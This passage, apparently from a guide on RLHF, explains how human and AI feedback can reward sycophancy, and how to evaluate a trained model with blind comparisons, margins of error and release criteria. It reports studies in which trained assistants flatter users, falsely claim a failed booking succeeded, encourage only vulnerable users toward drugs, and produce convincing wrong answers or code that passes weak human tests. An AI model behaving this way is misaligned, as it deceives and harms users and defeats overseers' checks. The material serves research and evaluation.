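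In the example, a gap of 1 means that raters choose the endorsing answer 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The best policy then endorses the belief in 36% of its answers at β = 0.5 and about 94% at β = 0.1. So the small preferences in the Meta study could still have a large effect after training.

Raters may favour answers that endorse a false belief because agreeing seems kinder, or because they hold the same belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and its data set had the largest gap for mistaken moral claims. This fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, since the data sets also differ in their prompts and models.

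The researchers tested how often real reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions in which the user also stated such a belief. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct them. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the belief scored higher on average.

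They then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from another policy. Picking from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the two sets of instructions may have produced answers in different styles, and a reward model might score an encouraging tone higher whatever the facts.

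The theory also suggests a repair, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = β × ln(average weight of endorsing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example with one extra point for endorsement, the penalty is 1 at any β, which cancels the extra reward and keeps the share at 20%. Among policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would produce, so it keeps as much as possible of what it learned about tone or clarity.

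However, the penalty doesn't bring the share below 20%. To apply it, a developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer endorses one, including by leaving it uncorrected. A policy could learn to exploit a weak detector. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

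### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on mistaken approval affected ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had combined several changes to GPT-4o, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

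The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before release tracked it. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few people's unease, and it released the model because users had responded well.

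The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

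The live test couldn't easily have caught this problem, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model. Like the reward, these measures favour answers that please users, so they can miss the same faults. Only the expert testers judged the model's behaviour as a whole, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid them more attention.

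OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user feedback looks good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar on 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

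### Learning which users to mislead

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one reward among many. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when user approval is the only reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with repeated rounds of KTO, using other language models to simulate the users and their feedback.

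In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users give poor feedback when the assistant admits the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users describe a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approve of answers that encourage them to give in. The starting model had safety training and almost always behaved well, yet it learned to give these harmful answers within a few rounds.

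Most real users wouldn't reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made only some users vulnerable in this way. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. A developer who tracked average approval, or read a few dozen conversations at random, could easily miss this.

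The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had asked for background details that implied the vulnerable users were gullible. Real people's weaknesses would probably be harder to spot from a conversation. The results show that a policy can learn to target a small group, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a real product.

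### More convincing without being more correct

Paid raters have no personal stake in an answer, but they can still mistake a well-argued answer for a correct one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known answers, so they could tell when people were wrong. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

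They trained models of 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task, the reward came either from a general model of preferences in Chatbot Arena or from one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, an answer earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a trial had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who were experienced in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people approved of them more often:

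| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, its code became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests, and wrong programs passed all the tests people wrote. In one case, its program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the student found its error because the code was clearly organised.

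However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults in the setup. During training, the code cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the text. Because the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, persuasive writing was the main thing training could reward.

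Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from the full text.

They didn't repeat the human study, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment, where the code had cut about a third of the prompts. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because real raters can't check long documents either. But their paper had presented the training as ordinary practice and hadn't mentioned the cuts.

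The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting errors in a policy's answers as it trains, but they are weak evidence that this happens whenever developers use RLHF. It seems most likely when the policy can't find the right answer and the rater can't check the answer it gives, as might happen with a research plan in an unfamiliar field.

### How much better judgement could help

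Both studies of raters include a comparison with perfect judgement. Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for actual correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those from policies trained on imitations of human judgement.

Sharma and colleagues picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picks were still sycophantic when Claude 2's reward model chose, compared with about 25% for a perfect selector that always preferred the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored made it choose truthful answers more often, though still far less often than the perfect selector.

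Developers could get closer to perfect judgement by giving raters an AI critic. The critic might point out that the letter about the loan never mentions the guarantee, and a rater who would have missed this could check it in a minute. Wen and colleagues list several such aids, including written critiques, generated test cases, breaking a task into smaller parts, and debates between models. But they found that most studies of these aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need the most help.

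A critic's claims also need checking. If it wrongly says that the guarantee has ended, a rater who can't judge the law may become more confident in the wrong answer. Developers can measure this by giving raters some answers with known errors and some without, then comparing the raters' accuracy with and without the critic. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, suggests asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better, but offers no experiments.

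### Time, sources and specialists

Time and sources help on the reading task. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had originally agreed on its correct answers, while people with three minutes accepted many wrong ones. But slightly more time wasn't enough on the programming task. The students spent 558 seconds on the trained policy's programs, compared with 540 on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The full test sets had an average of 34 tests per problem, while people in the trial had written two or three.

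Neither study measured what happens when the same raters get more time or access to the internet. Thorough checking would reduce the number of judgements a developer can afford. If looking up the law on guarantees turns a two-minute comparison into a twenty-minute one, the same budget buys a tenth as many comparisons. It makes sense to save such checks for answers with a factual claim that a rater can't judge from memory.

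A specialist such as a banker would notice the mistake about the guarantee at once, but skill doesn't always protect raters. The programming students all knew Python well and had passed a screening test, and the trained policy still misled them. Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less skilled raters, so a more skilled group might have done better.

The GPT-4o case suggests that specialists can also find problems by talking to a model at length. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem this way, even though users had liked the model's individual answers. The testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and the company had no rule for weighing their doubts against good results from a live test.

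### Changing the data or the judge

Developers can also look for bias in the comparisons before training on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user was right, then giving more weight to the types of prompt that need correction. If many of the users were right, this would keep the reward model from learning that agreeing is always better. They haven't tested whether policies trained on rebalanced data are less sycophantic.

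Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same team asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. They didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also made an opposite rubric for each value, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on each rubric.

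After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing. But the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes had the opposite effect.

### Waiting to see what happens

Some answers please people at first and disappoint them later. A user who is wrongly told that a ticket is booked gives a thumbs up, then finds out at the airport that it isn't. If asked again after the trip, the user would complain. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results with that plan.

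Delayed feedback can still reward bad advice if users give it before the harm appears. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They acted on the assistant's advice during the conversation, then gave feedback. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the assistant highly, so the policy learned to leave out the risks. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but a real smoker might also take years to regret the advice.

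Outcomes also depend on much more than the answer. The brother may take the letter badly even if the policy wrote it well, and the bank may never call in the guarantee. A developer would need many cases to separate the effect of the advice from luck, and would have to follow users for months with their permission. By then, the policy that gave the advice might no longer be in use.

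## Judging whether the trained model is better

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone knows how its advice turned out. They can't rely on the reward, because it can rise while the answers get worse. The best practical test is to have people compare answers from the new model and the old one without knowing which model wrote which.

### An evaluation someone could run

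Suppose a developer has trained a new version of the assistant that helped with the letter to the brother. To find out whether it is better, the developer could do this:

1. Collect about 400 requests from users whose conversations never entered the training data. Holding out single requests isn't enough, because the same person may ask for a second letter to the same brother.
2. Have both models answer each request once, with the settings that users will get. Delete anything that identifies a model, such as its name.
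3. Hire raters who labelled none of the training data, and show them the two answers in random order.
4. Let raters choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Without ties, a rater who sees no difference has to guess.
5. Report the win rate, its margin of error and the average length of each model's answers.

A tie can count as half a win, as in *ActReview* (2026), a study of models that write peer reviews. If the new model wins 180 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 144, its win rate is (180 + 30)/384 ≈ 54.7%.

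Answer length can change what the win rate means. Suppose the new model wrote the longer answer in three-quarters of the pairs, and won 60% of those but only 39% of the rest. Its overall win rate would still be about 55%, but weighting the two groups equally gives just under 50%. The new model's whole advantage may then come from writing more. The extra text could be a useful offer of other help or just padding, so someone should read a sample of the longer answers before deciding whether the model is better.

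### How many comparisons it takes

The usual 95% margin of error for a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is largest when *p* is 0.5. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 384 comparisons. Greater precision quickly becomes expensive:

| Comparisons | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 384 | 5 points |
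| 1,067 | 3 points |
| 9,604 | 1 point |

Ties reduce the margin of error slightly. In the example with 60 ties, the margin is 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 50.1% to 59.3% and only just excludes an even split.

With 384 comparisons, the margin of error is five points, but a test of that size will often miss a five-point advantage. If the true win rate is 55%, about half of all such tests will produce an interval that includes 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the developer needs about 784 comparisons.

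The comparisons also have to be independent. Having four raters judge each of 96 requests produces 384 judgements, but raters who read the same two letters tend to agree. If the correlation between their judgements is 0.5, the 384 judgements are equivalent to 384/(1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 154 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 8 points. Using more requests with one rater each is better for the same money.

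A large sample can't fix a poor measure of quality. Han and colleagues tested chatbots trained to get hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. They could therefore measure the rate of hearts precisely, but hearts were no better a measure of quality than in a small sample.

### The evidence from 2020 and 2022

The summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that RLHF could improve open-ended writing. The researchers held out about 5% of their 123,169 Reddit posts. For each model, raters compared its summaries with those that the original posters had written:

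| Model | Training | Raters preferred its summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | Supervised only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | Human feedback | 70% |

The smallest model therefore beat one about ten times its size. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it was fine-tuned only on Reddit posts.

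Some of the improvement came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. OpenAI also acknowledged that the posters' own summaries were fairly easy to beat. The researchers didn't test whether spending the same money on excellent demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning would have worked as well. They had trained their raters to share their own idea of a good summary, so the study shows that RLHF can teach a model a particular standard, which other readers may not share.

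Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). They still preferred it 71% of the time (±4 points) when the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

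These comparisons include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because GPT-3 had none. But Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and it ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group. So InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the tastes of the roughly 40 original raters, though both groups came from the same suppliers.

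Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. A win rate on customers' requests would not have revealed these losses. The model also sometimes accepted false premises and hedged on simple questions. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their instructions to raters to reward humility.

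### Recent results with human judges

Recent studies have tested models on more specialised work, with experts as judges. Most of these studies used human judgement less directly in training than InstructGPT did.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on consultations with simulated patients. An AI judge gave the reward, using criteria partly adapted from existing tools for assessing doctors' work. Board-certified physicians then compared consultations by the original and trained models, in random order and without knowing which was which. Across 97 cases, they preferred the trained model 87.6% of the time and the original 10.3%, with 2.1% ties.

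The physicians saw the biggest difference in how completely each model gathered information, preferring the trained model in 90.7% of cases. They called 77.3% of cases a tie on avoiding invented facts and found no significant difference. Consultations had grown from about 18 turns to 23 during training, so part of the overall preference may reflect the extra questions. In a separate review of cancer cases, specialists complained that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a patient.

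In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans over those of the original model 70.0% of the time (±5.3 points). The plans' average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. A win rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much, so a small but consistent improvement can produce a high win rate.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on expert-edited paragraphs of creative and other professional writing, treating each edited version as better than the draft. Nine experienced writers agreed with the best model's choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for the two paragraphs differed by more than a point. The researchers used this model to choose among revisions but did not train a policy on it, so the results show that a reward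 model can capture some of what experts like, but not how well it would continue to do so during reinforcement learning.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write sections they had removed from published papers. They built their rubrics by searching for criteria that would score the original human section above a model's version. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the trained model's sections to the starting model's by 16 to 2. The 95% interval for the win rate is about 65% to 99%. The experts were the researchers themselves, reading sections for their own papers, so they knew the subject very well but had a stake in the result.

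Together, these studies make a good case that training on human expertise can produce answers that experts prefer. They don't show that collecting human comparisons is the best way to supply that expertise, because none of them tested it against the alternatives.

### Panels, public votes, AI judges and experts

| Judge | What it measures | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of hired raters | Which answer people prefer under the developer's instructions | Raters may reward length or persuasive mistakes, and may share the training raters' tastes. |
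| Public voting site | Which answer visitors prefer on their own requests | Developers can tune style for voters, enter many versions or organise votes. |
| AI judge | How well an answer fits the judge's prompt and its learned habits | A policy can learn the length, polish or phrases that the judge likes. |
| Expert spot check | Whether a few answers contain serious faults | The developer may choose easy cases, and a small sample misses rare faults. |

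An advantage of voting sites is that people judge answers to their own questions. On *MedArena* (2026), clinicians enter medical questions and choose between answers from two random models. By November 2025, the site had collected 1,571 choices among 12 models, or about 24 per pair. Clinicians gave depth or clarity as the reason for their choice more often than accuracy. The rankings remained stable after correcting for length and formatting, so style alone doesn't explain them.

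Public votes can differ from professional judgement. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged each of 7,034 medical comparisons from Chatbot Arena and another public data set. Individual physicians matched the original label only 60% to 64% of the time. But all three physicians made the same choice on only 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two picked at random would agree about 70% of the time (55.2% plus a third of 44.8%). Medical training therefore seems to account for only part of the mismatch with the public. The physicians' total time, including revising rubrics, averaged about five minutes per comparison, so they can't have checked many claims in depth.

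Developers can also exploit luck on a public site. Suppose a company privately enters twenty equally good versions of a model, collects 384 comparisons for each, and publishes only the highest win rate. On average, that figure will be nearly 5 percentage points too high. A company that tests twenty saved copies on the same prompts and reports the winner's score inflates it in the same way, so the winner needs a second test on new prompts.

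AI judges are cheap enough to run every day, but their reliability depends on what they judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, mostly from sources with expert judges. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o and o1, beat guessing by a few points at most. Newer models tested by Li and colleagues seemed to favour machine-written text. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred sections written by either model to the published originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With an ordinary rubric, the model-written section won every time. The researchers chose high-quality papers so that they could assume the originals were better, but they didn't ask blind readers to confirm this.

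Length misleads AI judges as well as people. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), Li, Chang and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each with a different learned reward. GPT-4 gave their answers almost identical average scores, 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. Human evaluation showed that the model scoring 3.99 tended to write overly long answers, which had probably inflated its score.

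AI judges do better when people have told them exactly what to look for. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists helped set conditions for AI-written research papers before seeing any of the papers. The automatic verdict on whether a paper had followed the scientist's direction matched the scientist's own in all 41 cases. For major weaknesses that the rubrics covered, agreement was about 80%. The rubrics mostly missed subjective criticisms, such as "do not tell a story". The researchers therefore recommend automatic checks for stated conditions and expert review for scientific merit.

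In the fixed-budget study's check on helpfulness, the AI judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with one another. Even so, such a judge isn't equivalent to a panel of people, because a panel's mistakes may partly cancel out, whereas a consistent bias in the judge, such as favouring polished prose, would apply to all 384 requests.

Experts are most useful for finding faults serious enough to count for more than a lost comparison. If a reply about chest pain leaves out a warning sign, ten well-written letters shouldn't offset it. But small checks give weak assurance about rare faults. If experts read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. A developer who expects millions of medical questions would also need experts to test the cases most likely to go wrong.

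### Testing with the judge used in training

Training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates. If the developer then tests the model with the same judge, the overrated answers count as improvements.

Liévin and colleagues used the training judge and rubric to score their model on new cases, and found that its average score for managing the patient's condition rose from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. They say these results mainly confirm that the model had learned to optimise its training signals, and they rely on other tests for their main evidence. On two sets of cases from an outside benchmark, correct diagnoses rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points, but both gains were small enough to be due to chance. The physicians' comparisons are therefore much stronger evidence than the rubric scores.

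Changing the judge while keeping its criteria removes only part of the problem. Li and colleagues used one AI model as the training judge and GPT-5.6 for the test. They also scored the writing on three successive sets of rubrics, with the human originals fixed at 10:

| Rubrics | Before training | After training | Claude 5.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, used in training | 8.1 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
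| Second set, used in training | 10.4 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Third set, kept for testing | 8.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

On the first set, the trained model appears to write better than both the human experts and a leading commercial model. On the set kept for testing, it scores below the experts and ties with the commercial model. It improved by 1.2 points on the test set, compared with 3.2 on the first. The researchers ranked models by their lowest score across the three sets so that a model couldn't reach the top by doing well on just one.

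*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also kept the training judge out of the evaluation and trained each method in the main comparison three times from different random starting points. A developer who trains only once can't tell whether a better method or a lucky run produced the gain.

Even a measure that wasn't used in training can become worse at predicting people's preferences as the policy changes. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that its scores matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. An automatic measure therefore needs to be checked again against people's choices for each new model.

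Human evaluation can be circular in the same way. If the raters who provided the training judgements also judge the final model, their shared tastes and blind spots affect both stages. New raters reduce the influence of the original raters' tastes, but they may overlook the same invented bank rule.

### Results that should block a release

A developer should write down the conditions for release before seeing the results, because it is easy to explain away a bad number afterwards. For a model meant to give better open-ended answers, any of these results should stop the release until someone has investigated and fixed the cause:

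- The margin of error around the win rate from new human raters includes 50%, or the whole interval lies below it.
- The new model's advantage disappears after a correction for length.
- An AI judge's scores have gone up while people's preference for the answers has gone down.
- Experts find more serious errors than in the old model's answers, or a new kind of dangerous error.
- The new model endorses more of users' false beliefs or invents more facts.
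- Scores on translation, mathematics or another checkable task fall by more than the limit set in advance.
- One group of users gets clearly worse answers, even though the average has improved.
- Experienced testers think something is wrong and nobody has explained why, as happened before the GPT-4o release.
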